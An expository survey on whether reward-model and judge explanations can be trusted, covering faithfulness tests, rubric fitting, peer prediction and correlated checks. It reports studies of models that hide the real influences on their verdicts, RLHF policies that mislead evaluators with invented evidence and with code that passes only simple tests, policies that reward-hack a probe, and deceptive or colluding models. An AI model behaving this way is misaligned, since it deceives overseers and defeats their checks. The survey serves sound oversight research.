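An explanation of a reward model's verdict is harder to check than a critique of an answer. People can check a critique against the answer, but the explanation is a claim about the reward model itself. Suppose a reward model prefers program A to program B, and the explanation is that B crashes when its input is empty. A programmer can confirm the crash by running B. But the reward model may have preferred A only because A had more comments, in which case it would also prefer a well-commented program that crashes.

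### Kinds of explanation

Some explanations give the reason for a single verdict, such as the crash. Others describe what a reward model rewards in general, for example "long answers with headings score higher". A developer who wants to know what a policy will learn needs a general description, because training involves too many verdicts to read about one by one.

A judge model can write down its own reasons, but for a standard reward model another system has to infer them from the scores. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a language model to infer the reasons for individual verdicts. The language model looks for features that a small edit could add or remove. These may be real improvements, such as better reasoning, or shortcuts, such as unnecessary length. Its instructions are to explain "the reward model's preference, not which response is actually better". If the proposed reason is unnecessary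 length, a developer can shorten the response and see whether its score falls.

An explanation is faithful if it names the considerations that produced the verdict, and plausible if people find it convincing. For example, a reward model might prefer program A because it contains the word "certainly", while its stated explanation is that program B crashes on empty input. The stated explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and the faithful one would sound absurd as a reason to prefer a program.

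Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, give a formal version. If $X$ is the evidence in the texts, $r$ the judge's ranking and $e$ its explanation, they require

$$\Pr(r \mid X, e) = \Pr(r \mid X).$$

The condition is that the explanation shouldn't reveal an influence on the ranking from outside the texts. This can't be a complete definition, because an explanation that was always blank would also satisfy it. Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify and test something simpler. They label two summaries with their true sources, with the sources swapped, or with a meaningless official-looking badge, and check whether the verdict and the explanation stay the same. The judges' verdicts and explanations often moved towards the labels. Passing this test wouldn't prove that a judge's explanations are faithful, though, because a judge that always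 picks the longer summary and praises its accuracy would also pass.

### Predicting new verdicts

If an explanation names what a reward model responds to, a person who reads it should get better at predicting the model's other verdicts. A test by simulation measures this:

1. Show a predictor, which can be a person or another model, a pair of responses and the reward model's verdict on them.
2. Show a related pair and ask which response the reward model will prefer.
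3. Ask again after showing the explanation of the first verdict.
4. Run the reward model on the new pair and compare.

The test doesn't require anyone to know which response is better, so it works just as well for a superhuman reward model. *Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be self-consistent. It treats faithfulness as a consistency check of this kind, comparing the factors a model calls decisive with its behavior when those factors change.

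Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible, which they call the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the NSG is $0.09/0.30 = 30\%$. A negative value means the explanations misled the predictor.

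The result depends on the choice of new cases. If they are nearly identical to the original, the predictor can repeat the first verdict. If they are too different, the explanation may not contain enough information. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work in which a model's answer is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation is that it compared their weights. That explanation could be perfectly faithful, but it doesn't help anyone predict the model's answer for a pea and a dollar bill unless they know the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

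An explanation can also predict well but be wrong about the cause. If answers with citations are usually longer, the explanation "it rewards citations" will often predict which answer scores higher, even if the reward model rewards only length. Editing one feature at a time can show which one affects the score. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates such experiments with a system called CHIVE. An AI investigator finds an unexpected behavior, makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, and measures how often the behavior occurs after each one.

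In one investigation, Google's Gemma 3 27B wrongly described the range of a function with parameters called `max` and `min` in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. Karvonen and colleagues rely on these measured outcomes and don't treat the investigator's written explanations as ground truth. An investigation costs about $1 to $2, and should cost less for a standard reward model, which gives the same score every time and so doesn't need 30 samples.

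### Describing a reward model with a rubric

A rubric can serve as a general description of a reward model, and a judge model can apply it to new cases, which automates the simulation test. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, use this idea in Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), a method that OpenAI published in March 2026. ARGO searches for a rubric that makes a judge's preferences match those of a reward model:

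$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y_1,y_2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{rm}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x),\ \mathrm{llm}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, \text{rubric})\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathrm{rm}$ is the reward model's probability that the first response is better, and $\mathrm{llm}$ is the probability from the judge with the rubric. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. For probabilities $p$ and $q$ it equals

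$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

If the reward model gives 90%, the penalty is 0.04 for a judge that gives 80%, 0.23 for one that gives 60%, and 1.76 for one that gives 10%. The objective therefore penalizes a rubric most for contradicting a confident verdict.

A language model writes the rubrics and learns by reinforcement learning, while the judge stays fixed. Each round has four steps:

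1. The rubric writer proposes several rubrics, each with criteria and a scoring scheme.
2. The judge applies each rubric to a set of response pairs, and the rubric's score is its agreement with the reward model.
3. Training makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics like those that scored well.
4. The system reviews what worked and what didn't, and rewrites the writer's prompt accordingly.

Sodhi and colleagues applied this to reward models trained on two groups' preferences between chatbot responses. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and population B consisted of experts on OpenAI's policies. On held-out pairs, the best approach for population A agreed with the reward model about 76% of the time. Rubrics trained directly on the users' choices reached about 64%. The researchers think the reward model had averaged out noise in those choices, which left a clearer pattern for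 a rubric to describe.

The researchers don't say which labels they scored the 64% against, which affects how to interpret the difference. Suppose users' choices match the reward model's verdicts 77% of the time, and a rubric matches those verdicts 76% of the time, with independent errors. The same rubric would match users' choices only $0.77 \times 0.76 + 0.23 \times 0.24 \approx 64\%$ of the time. If the researchers scored each rubric against the kind of labels it was trained on, noise in the test labels alone could produce a gap of this size.

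The rubrics exposed preferences that would have been hard to find by reading thousands of comparisons:

| | Population A (ordinary users) | Population B (policy experts) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores higher | Code, lists and steps, even with minor inaccuracies; a confident tone; accepting the user's premise | Direct answers; factual accuracy; refusals under 60 words |
| Scores lower | Caution; refusing to guess; abstract explanations | Long menus of options; invented details; false claims to have done something, such as sent an email |

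A policy trained on population A's reward model could learn to flatter users and make things up confidently. But the rubrics don't isolate the two groups' tastes, because the groups also saw different prompts and responses.

Sodhi and colleagues also examined a reward model trained on people's judgments of how web pages looked. The rubric gave the most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to usability and whether the page worked. In one comparison, the reward model gave the higher score to the page with the better layout, even though that page's buttons were broken. This is unsurprising given the training data, but it would matter a lot if a developer used the score to train a model that builds websites.

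### What the unexplained remainder could hide

The population A rubric disagreed with the reward model on about 24% of pairs. Some of these disagreements may be trivial. If the reward model gives a response a 52% chance of being better and the judge gives it 48%, the KL divergence is only 0.003, but the pair counts as a full disagreement. Sodhi and colleagues don't report how confident the reward model was on the pairs where they disagreed.

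Other disagreements could be serious but rare. Suppose the reward model prefers code with a certain security hole, and the hole matters in 1 of every 200 pairs. A rubric that omits it loses at most half a percentage point of agreement. But a policy trained against the reward model may learn to put that hole in most of its programs. Agreement measured on ordinary responses is a poor guide to this risk, because training changes which responses are common.

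Some of the 76% agreement doesn't come from the rubric. A judge without the rubric would still agree with the reward model on many pairs, because both usually prefer the better answer. If that judge agreed on 68% of pairs, the rubric would have added 8 points out of a possible 32, for an NSG of 25%.

A bigger difficulty for superhuman reward models is that the judge has to apply the criteria the rubric names. In the example of the two password checks, the faster one reveals the password through its response time. "Prefers secure code" could describe a reward model that accounts for this attack and one that misses it. A judge that misses the attack will agree with the reward model that also misses it and disagree with the one that accounts for it. The better reward model would then seem to have a larger unexplained remainder, even though the rubric described it correctly.

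Sodhi and colleagues learned one rubric for each domain, which is too coarse if a reward model uses different standards for sales reports and legal documents. They also haven't tested whether deleting an unwanted criterion from a rubric and training a policy with the edited version removes the behavior that the criterion rewarded.

Another option is to make the rubric the reward model. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits coefficients that show how much each rubric criterion contributes to the reward. This makes the trade-offs between criteria explicit, although the score on each criterion can still be wrong for unexplained reasons. For two of the three model families tested, this reward model agreed with neural reward models about as closely as those models agreed with each other. The paper cautions that closer agreement isn't necessarily desirable, since the neural models may have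 the faults that a rubric should remove.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

For single verdicts, researchers can compare a judge model's stated reasons with those that people gave. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the February 2026 study in which Wang and colleagues split people's explanations into separate reasons, calls the result rationale consistency. If $R_k$ is the set of human reasons for comparison $k$, and $S_k$ is the best total score from matching them with the judge's reasons, then

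$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{|R_k|}.$$

Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so a vague remark such as "B is better written" can't count more than once. In the advertising example, o3 matched three of the human expert's four reasons and scored 75%, while o3-mini matched none.

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models. Across the whole dataset, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3 but had almost 50% lower rationale consistency. Gemini 3 Flash also had much lower rationale consistency than Gemini 3 Pro at similar accuracy. Changing the model that did the matching hardly affected the scores. The ranking of models stayed similar on creative writing, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

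The study calls right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. Nothing in the results suggests that o3-mini had such a plan. The metric also does not measure faithfulness, because a judge that chose a response by its length and then listed every human reason would score 100%.

Training experiments provide better evidence that reasons affect how well a judge works. Wang and colleagues multiplied a reward for the correct verdict by a reward for matching human reasons, so a model needed both to score well. Most of the improvement in matching human reasons didn't carry over to creative writing, where rationale consistency rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%. Training on verdicts alone lowered it to 16.8%. Wang and colleagues also used each judge to train a policy. On a creative-writing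 benchmark, the policy trained with the verdicts-and-reasons judge scored 69.1%, and the one trained with the verdict-only judge scored 62.0%. On a set of difficult prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference that could be noise.

### Rewarding critiques that resemble human ones

RM-NLHF, the January 2026 method from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, also trains on people's reasons. Wang and colleagues use an AI model to extract the core points of a human critique and of the reward model's critique, then measure their overlap with the F1 score. F1 combines the share of the reward model's points that match human ones with the share of human points that it found. Apart from a penalty for bad formatting, the reward is

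$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong,}\\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1 \le 0.5,\\ 1+\lambda & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1 > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

Few datasets contain human critiques, so the researchers train another model, MetaRM, to predict the bonus for examples without them. They keep updating MetaRM during training. A version trained only at the start became less accurate as the reward model's critiques changed.

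For a 7-billion-parameter reward model, adding the bonus raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, but that isn't the average of the seven scores it lists.) The critiques also became less generic, with words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" appearing more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

The most convincing result comes from programming problems, where tests show whether a solution works. A language model solved 77.1% of the problems by itself. When a reward model trained only on verdicts picked one of eight solutions, the success rate fell to 75.0%. When RM-NLHF picked instead, the rate rose to 86.0%. This result doesn't depend on similarity to human critiques, so the reward model must have learned something useful about code from people's reasons.

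### Are human reasons the right standard above human level?

The reasons people give for their judgments can help train a reward model when it judges worse than they do, or about as well. For a superhuman reward model, these reasons have the same problem as human labels, because they can omit things the model notices. A model that notices code is vulnerable to a timing attack will get no credit for it if the human reviewer wrote only about speed and readability.

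Both methods can penalize valid reasons that people missed. Suppose a person names one serious flaw, and the reward model names that flaw and two other serious ones. One third of the model's points match the person's, and it found the person's only point, so $F_1 = 2 \times \frac13 \times 1 / (\frac13 + 1) = 0.5$. RM-NLHF gives the bonus only above 0.5, so the reward model would have done better to leave out the other two flaws. RM-NLHF uses F1 because rewarding only the share of human points found tended to cause reward hacking, presumably by letting the model list every flaw it could think of.

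*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses average precision as the reward, which gives the judge more credit when reasons that match a person's are near the top of its list. If a person gave two reasons and the judge lists those two first, followed by a valid new one, its reward is $\frac12(\frac11 + \frac22) = 1$. If it rates the new reason as most important and lists it first, the reward drops to $\frac12(\frac12 + \frac23) \approx 0.58$. Training on this reward would teach the judge to list the reasons people gave first, even when it rates a reason they missed as more important.

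Above human level, a better standard would be whether each reason is true and important, whoever thought of it, but that is harder to measure. RM-NLHF tested models on judging critiques directly, with no human critique for comparison. On the 49 hand-labeled examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time, compared with 92% when it measured overlap with the human critique's core points. GPT-5-mini fell from 86% to 49%. Newer models may do better, and the comparison might favor overlap if the human critiques influenced the people who labeled the examples. For now, human reasons seem to be a useful standard for tasks that people understand, but a poor one for deciding whether a reward model has surpassed people.

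### From explanation to trust

An argument for trusting a reward model because of its explanations needs three premises:

1. The explanation is faithful.
2. People can tell whether the stated reasons are sound.
3. If the reasons are sound, the verdict is correct.

The evidence on the first premise is mixed. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave judge models pairs of responses with invented date labels, one 1950 and the other 2025. They measured how much swapping the labels changed the judges' choices and how often the judges mentioned the dates in their reasons.

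| Judge model | Shift, factual answers | Dates mentioned | Shift, creative writing | Dates mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 46% | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32% | 57% | 29% | 5% |

Claude 3 Haiku's choices in creative writing shifted by 71%, and it never mentioned the dates. Arguably, a judge may reasonably consider the date of an answer to a scientific question because a recent answer is more likely to be right, but a faithful explanation should then mention the date. The models are old, and each condition had only 100 pairs, so the results don't show how often current judges leave such influences out of their explanations.

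Newer studies have found omissions without planting labels. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automatically searched for characteristics that changed seven models' decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions but didn't appear as justifications in their reasoning. They found familiar biases, such as gender and race, and less expected ones, such as Spanish fluency and the formality of the writing. Karvonen and colleagues also found cases of unfaithful reasoning when they ran CHIVE on reasoning models with ordinary prompts.

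An explanation can omit a factor and still give true reasons. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes recent work suggesting that a model may leave out an influential cue because its reasoning was too short to include everything. This is a fair objection to calling every omission unfaithful, but it does little to justify trust, because the missing factor could be the shortcut that a policy will exploit.

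Reading a judge's full reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step of a model's reasoning contributed to its final answer. They restarted the model 50 times after each step and counted how often it reached the same answer. In one geometry solution, two steps in which the model looked for an error seemed equally important, but one left the probability of the final answer unchanged while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. Judge models that saw only the text fell far short of the best score the measurements allowed for finding the important steps. Training a critic to find these steps helped considerably when the answer was wrong, but much less when it was right. The models that produced the reasoning were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

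Mayne and colleagues present the best evidence for self-explanations. They used 7,000 pairs of related cases, such as two patients whose records differed in one or two details, and asked 18 models for yes-or-no decisions with explanations. Five other models then tried to predict the decision on the second case. Explanations from every model improved these predictions, with NSG between 11% and 37%.

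Most of that gain doesn't require self-knowledge. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had made the same decision, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the Qwen 3 models, for example, it fell from 34.2% to 31.2%, so the other model's explanations were about 90% as useful as the model's own. The gain fell in all five model families, so models probably do have some knowledge of their own reasons that other models lack.

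Some explanations were badly misleading. All five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation in roughly 6% to 9% of cases with larger recent models, and 15% with the smallest. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was avoiding active intervention. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. The experiment covered settings where models had no obvious incentive to hide their reasons. Mayne and colleagues also warn that an average gain is not enough where safety requires a guarantee.

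Explanations taken from a model's activations might avoid relying on the model's own account of its behavior. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor three tools that describe activations in words, but none of them improved its predictions about which edits would change the model's behavior. The tools had worked in earlier tests on models with implanted quirks. In this test, their descriptions usually included both the feature and the behavior, but almost never a causal link between them.

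Training can improve self-explanation, at least on narrow tests. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trains a model using a simulator that predicts the model's answer from its explanation. Karvonen and colleagues report that training a model to predict how edits affect its own behavior carried over to new kinds of prompts, while training it to write explanations had mixed results. They also cite a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

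Developers don't yet test for faithfulness in a standard way. In 2025, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of reasoning faithfulness. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI now report such evaluations but use different methods, and that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set.

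### Can people tell sound reasons from persuasive ones?

The second premise can fail even when a model does not intend to mislead. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when training rewards a model for convincing people. A 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. The evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right.

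Training a policy against a reward model that imitated people's judgments of such arguments led evaluators to approve the policy's answers 6 percentage points more often, but barely improved its accuracy. Evaluators accepted 41.0% of its wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. A reward model trained on general chat preferences had almost the same effect, raising that rate from 46.7% to 70.2%. The policy had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent but false arguments.

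Something similar happened with programs, which evaluators could run. Approval rose by 14.3 points, and evaluators accepted wrong programs 18.3 points more often. The researchers had noticed that people usually tried only a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest ones. The model learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed the evaluators' tests and were harder to read.

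This work is old by AI standards, and evaluators with more time would have caught more errors, but the cause remains. If developers reward a judge model for explanations that people approve of, it can learn to write convincing explanations for wrong verdicts. Filan raised the same danger about critiques that merely sound good.

People can also become more confident without learning much. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without and then with its explanation of a related answer. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 1-to-5 scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance.

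Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. In other cases, participants changed a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that didn't affect GPT-4's answer. The study's AI predictors gained far more from explanations than people did, by about 15 percentage points for the stronger one and 30 for the weaker one. A good simulation score from an AI predictor therefore doesn't show that people can use the explanation.

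### Do sound reasons make the verdict correct?

A faithful explanation can contain only true reasons and still support a wrong verdict. Suppose the reward model prefers the insecure password check because it is faster and simpler. The programmers can confirm that both claims are true, and both did produce the verdict. The verdict is still wrong, because the check is vulnerable to timing attacks, which matters more and which the explanation doesn't mention. The third premise therefore requires the reasons to be complete enough to decide the question, and people who don't know about timing attacks can't tell that a reason is missing.

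A model's verdict may not follow from the reasons it gives. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports that a judge rewarded only for matching human reasons began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Tapwal and colleagues try to strengthen the connection by making the judge write notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations, before it gives any scores. The judge can't change the notes afterwards and has to base its scores on them. This made verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to misleading labels. The judge could still pick evidence to suit a preference it had already formed, but the notes give people a fixed record to compare with the scores.

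An explanation can justify a low score by identifying one fatal flaw, if the flaw is confirmed. For example, a program that deletes the user's files by mistake is a bad program, however elegant it is. A high score is harder to justify, because a program can be fast, readable and well tested and still have a flaw that nobody found. Explanations can therefore justify more trust in a reward model's low scores than in its high ones. The absence of a good explanation is weak evidence about whether a score is correct, since a correct score may depend on information that the model can't express in words.

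Suppose a reward model gives a program a low score and explains that the program deletes files. Once people confirm this fatal flaw, they can reject the program without knowing whether the flaw actually caused the low score. They need the explanation to be faithful, meaning that it gives the actual reason for the score, when they want to rely on the model's next score without checking it. If the deletion lowered the score, the model may also penalize the same mistake in another program. If only the formatting lowered it, a neatly formatted program that deletes files could get a high score.

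## How far several checks together justify trust

Leike's argument from many checks suggests that if a reward model passes enough of them, the results together would be good evidence that it can be trusted. The strength of that evidence depends more on how independent the checks are than on how many there are. If the same blind spot lets a bad model pass all of them, the later passes add very little.

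Suppose a developer is 80% confident that a reward model is sound, meaning reliable enough for its intended use. Sound models pass a certain check 95% of the time, and unsound ones pass it 30% of the time. After one pass, Bayes' rule gives a confidence of

$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.95}{0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.30} = \frac{0.76}{0.82} \approx 93\%.$$

Passing one check multiplies the odds that the model is sound by $0.95/0.30 \approx 3.2$. Passing three independent checks applies this factor three times, raising the odds from 4 to 1 to about 127 to 1.

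| Three checks with these pass rates | After one pass | After three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 93% | 99% |
| Fully correlated, so a model passes all or none | 93% | 93% |
| Unsound models pass as often as sound ones | 80% | 80% |

Independence here means that among unsound models, those that passed one check are no more likely than the others to pass the next, and that the same is true among sound models. If a model passes two of three independent checks and fails the third, confidence in it drops to 74%, lower than before any checks.

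The developer may also have to consider several kinds of unsound model. Suppose the 20% chance that the model is unsound includes a 15% chance that it is an ordinary faulty model, which passes each check 30% of the time. The remaining 5% is the chance that it is a human simulator, which reports what people would believe and passes as often as a sound model. Three independent passes then raise confidence to 93.6%. Further passes can never raise it above $80/85 \approx 94.1\%$, because they don't help distinguish a human simulator from a sound model.

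To judge whether two checks are independent, a developer can ask what single mistake would let a bad model pass both. In the password example, the reward model prefers an insecure program because the programmers who labeled its training data had never heard of timing attacks. For the same reason, the model passes the swap test, the paraphrase test and a test with bugs that those programmers planted. Measuring the program's response times doesn't depend on what the programmers know, so it could expose the mistake.

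### Agreement with a second reward model

Evaluators without labels may be tempted to use another model's scores instead. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike suggests training a policy with AI-assisted human judgments, then evaluating it with a reward model trained differently, using weak-to-strong methods on human labels. This second reward model tests the policy, not the first reward model. But if it gives low scores to outputs that the policy's training rewarded, at least one of the two signals is wrong.

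Agreement between two reward models is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose each model picks the better of two answers 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of pairs and are right on almost 99% of those. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree but are still right only 90% of the time.

Without ground truth, an evaluator sees only how often two models agree. If they agree on 90% of pairs, each might be about 95% accurate and err independently, in which case they would be wrong on 0.3% of the pairs they agree on. Or each might be 90% accurate and share half of its errors with the other, in which case they would be wrong on 5.6% of those pairs.

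Error consistency measures how much errors overlap. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies, then

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The two models that share half of their errors have $k = (0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) \approx 0.44$, compared with 0 for independent models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) extends this measure to account for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is. Calculating the expected agreement still requires knowing the correct answers, so an evaluator can measure the overlap only on tasks that have labels.

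Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the similarity expected by chance. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so the trend doesn't seem to arise mainly because the questions that accurate models still get wrong are harder. The study used only multiple-choice questions and models released before February 2025, so it is indirect evidence about current reward models. If the trend has continued, though, a second model's agreement justifies less trust now than it did then.

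They also had nine judge models mark 39 models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). The pattern also held across model families, so using a judge from another developer doesn't guarantee independence.

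### How many labels a judge model can save

When correct labels are available but expensive, a developer can buy a few and use a judge model for the rest. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how much this saves. The standard method averages the judge's scores over many outputs, then corrects the average using a small labeled sample. If the judge approves 78% of all outputs, and its approval rate in the sample is 12 percentage points below the share that are correct, the corrected estimate is 90%.

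The theorem makes four assumptions:

1. Each output has a correct score of 0 or 1, and the judge also gives it 0 or 1.
2. The evaluator picks the outputs to label at random.
3. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average whatever errors the judge makes.
4. The judge's scores match the correct ones at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's outputs are correct.

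Under the first three assumptions, using the judge makes each correct label worth at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$ labels without it, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the correct ones. The fourth assumption implies that $\rho^2 \le 0.5$, so the judge helps at most as much as doubling the number of correct labels would, however many outputs it scores.

The saving is often smaller. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the judge correctly scores 85% of the right outputs and 85% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, the judge rejects 85 of the 100 wrong ones and 135 of the 900 right ones. Most of its rejections are false alarms, so they are a poor guide to how often the model is wrong. Here $\rho^2 \approx 0.26$, and an evaluator who would have needed 1,000 labels without the judge still needs about 740.

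In tests on a knowledge benchmark and a chatbot benchmark, Dorner and colleagues found savings above a factor of two only when the best models of the time judged a much weaker one. They extended the limit to judges that output probabilities, but only for the standard correction method. The limit doesn't apply if judging is much easier than the task itself, or if developers have enough data to train a specialized judge that is more accurate than the model. A better way of choosing which outputs to label might also help somewhat.

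Skipping the correction is risky even with an accurate judge. A judge whose scores are right 85% of the time can overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so in the worst case it reliably ranks only models that are more than 30 points apart. It can even reverse a ranking when its own answers to yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key. If two models both get right everything that the judge gets right, the better model disagrees with the key more often and gets the lower score.

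The same limit applies to a reward model that chooses between two answers, if its choices are treated as the outputs being judged. A judge no more accurate than the reward model can at most halve the number of expert verdicts needed to measure the reward model's accuracy. If experts can't supply any correct verdicts, there is nothing to correct the judge's scores against.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction tries to make agreement more informative by rewarding answers that help predict other answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, describes a version for language models. The presentation slides introduce the idea with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, not the obvious 3 given by the ratio of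 the radii, because going around the larger circle adds a turn.

Someone who knows that the answer to a math puzzle is 4 can guess that many others will say 3, but someone who believes it is 3 has no reason to expect anyone to say 4. A person who can't solve the puzzle could therefore find the better mathematician of the two by asking each to predict the other's answer.

For language models, Qiu and colleagues leave the predicting to a separate model, which they call the expert although it can be much weaker than the models it evaluates. It estimates the probability of one model's answer $A_t$, then estimates it again after reading another model's answer $A_s$. The model that wrote $A_s$ scores

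$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t).$$

If reading $A_s$ raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is $\log 2.5 \approx 0.92$. If it lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the score is $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$. Every model takes each role in turn, and nobody needs to know the correct answer.

A theorem guarantees that, under this method, no model can expect to gain by lying if all the others report honestly and all the models start from the same probabilities for everyone's answers. Qiu and colleagues prove that this remains approximately true when the starting probabilities differ, provided there are enough models and experts and they all come from the same population. Neither result rules out several models lying together.

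To test the method, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well. In a separate test, ordinary judges did worse than chance at telling honest from deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were over 100 times larger than the expert. The researchers attribute this to a weak expert being unable to work out the answer itself. It therefore relies more on the other model's answer, so a misleading answer lowers that model's score more.

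Detecting models that were told to lie is easier than detecting honest mistakes. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the correlation between peer-prediction scores and the correctness of individual answers was −0.16, compared with 0.24 for an ordinary judge of that size. The best expert, with half a billion parameters, reached 0.19. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

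The method can also fail when deceptive models are common. In an experiment with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the four were deceptive. A smaller expert worked better, but gave mixed results when three were deceptive.

The slides also acknowledge that a superhuman reward model has no incentive to report information that the rest of the group lacks, because reporting it doesn't help to predict the others' answers. In the password example, if only one model knows about timing attacks, it may do better by giving the programmers' usual view. The slides propose using a large and varied group, so that no model can be sure it is the only one with the information. They describe the remedies for this problem and for collusion as closer to heuristics than to robust solutions. A varied group would also be harder to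 assemble if models increasingly made the same mistakes.

### Keeping checks out of training

In the 2023 interview with Filan, Leike distinguished training methods, which developers use to improve a model, from validation methods, which they use to find out whether the training worked. Training can produce an honest model or one that only pretends to be honest. A validation check can help developers tell which they have, because they haven't selected the model for passing it. Leike's example was looking inside a model for evidence that it is plotting against people. Developers can use some techniques for either purpose.

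A check can lose its value even if no one trains on it directly. Suppose a developer's training recipe has an 80% chance of being sound, and each model from an unsound recipe independently has a 30% chance of passing a check. The developer trains a model, runs the check, and starts again with a new random seed if the model fails. Within ten attempts, an unsound recipe produces a passing model with probability

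$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%.$$

A sound recipe almost always produces a passing model too. Someone who hears only that the final model passed should therefore remain about 80% confident that the recipe is sound. A pass on the first attempt would have justified 93% confidence. A developer can preserve much of the lost information by reporting how many models failed.

Training directly on a check can do more damage. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project at Stanford, gives a small example. A language model with half a billion parameters had to combine a few numbers to reach a target. The students trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether a solution was correct. On new problems, the probe ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one about 98% of the time. Using it to pick the best of 16 solutions raised accuracy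 from 55% to 67%.

They then used the probe's output as the training reward. Over 100 training steps, the probe's average estimate that solutions were correct rose from 45% to 99%, while actual accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. In a second run from an earlier version of the model, every solution came to include several stock features of careful reasoning, such as "step by step" or numbered steps, compared with 15% after ordinary training. The probe had apparently learned to associate this style with correct answers, and the policy learned to produce the style without doing the arithmetic.

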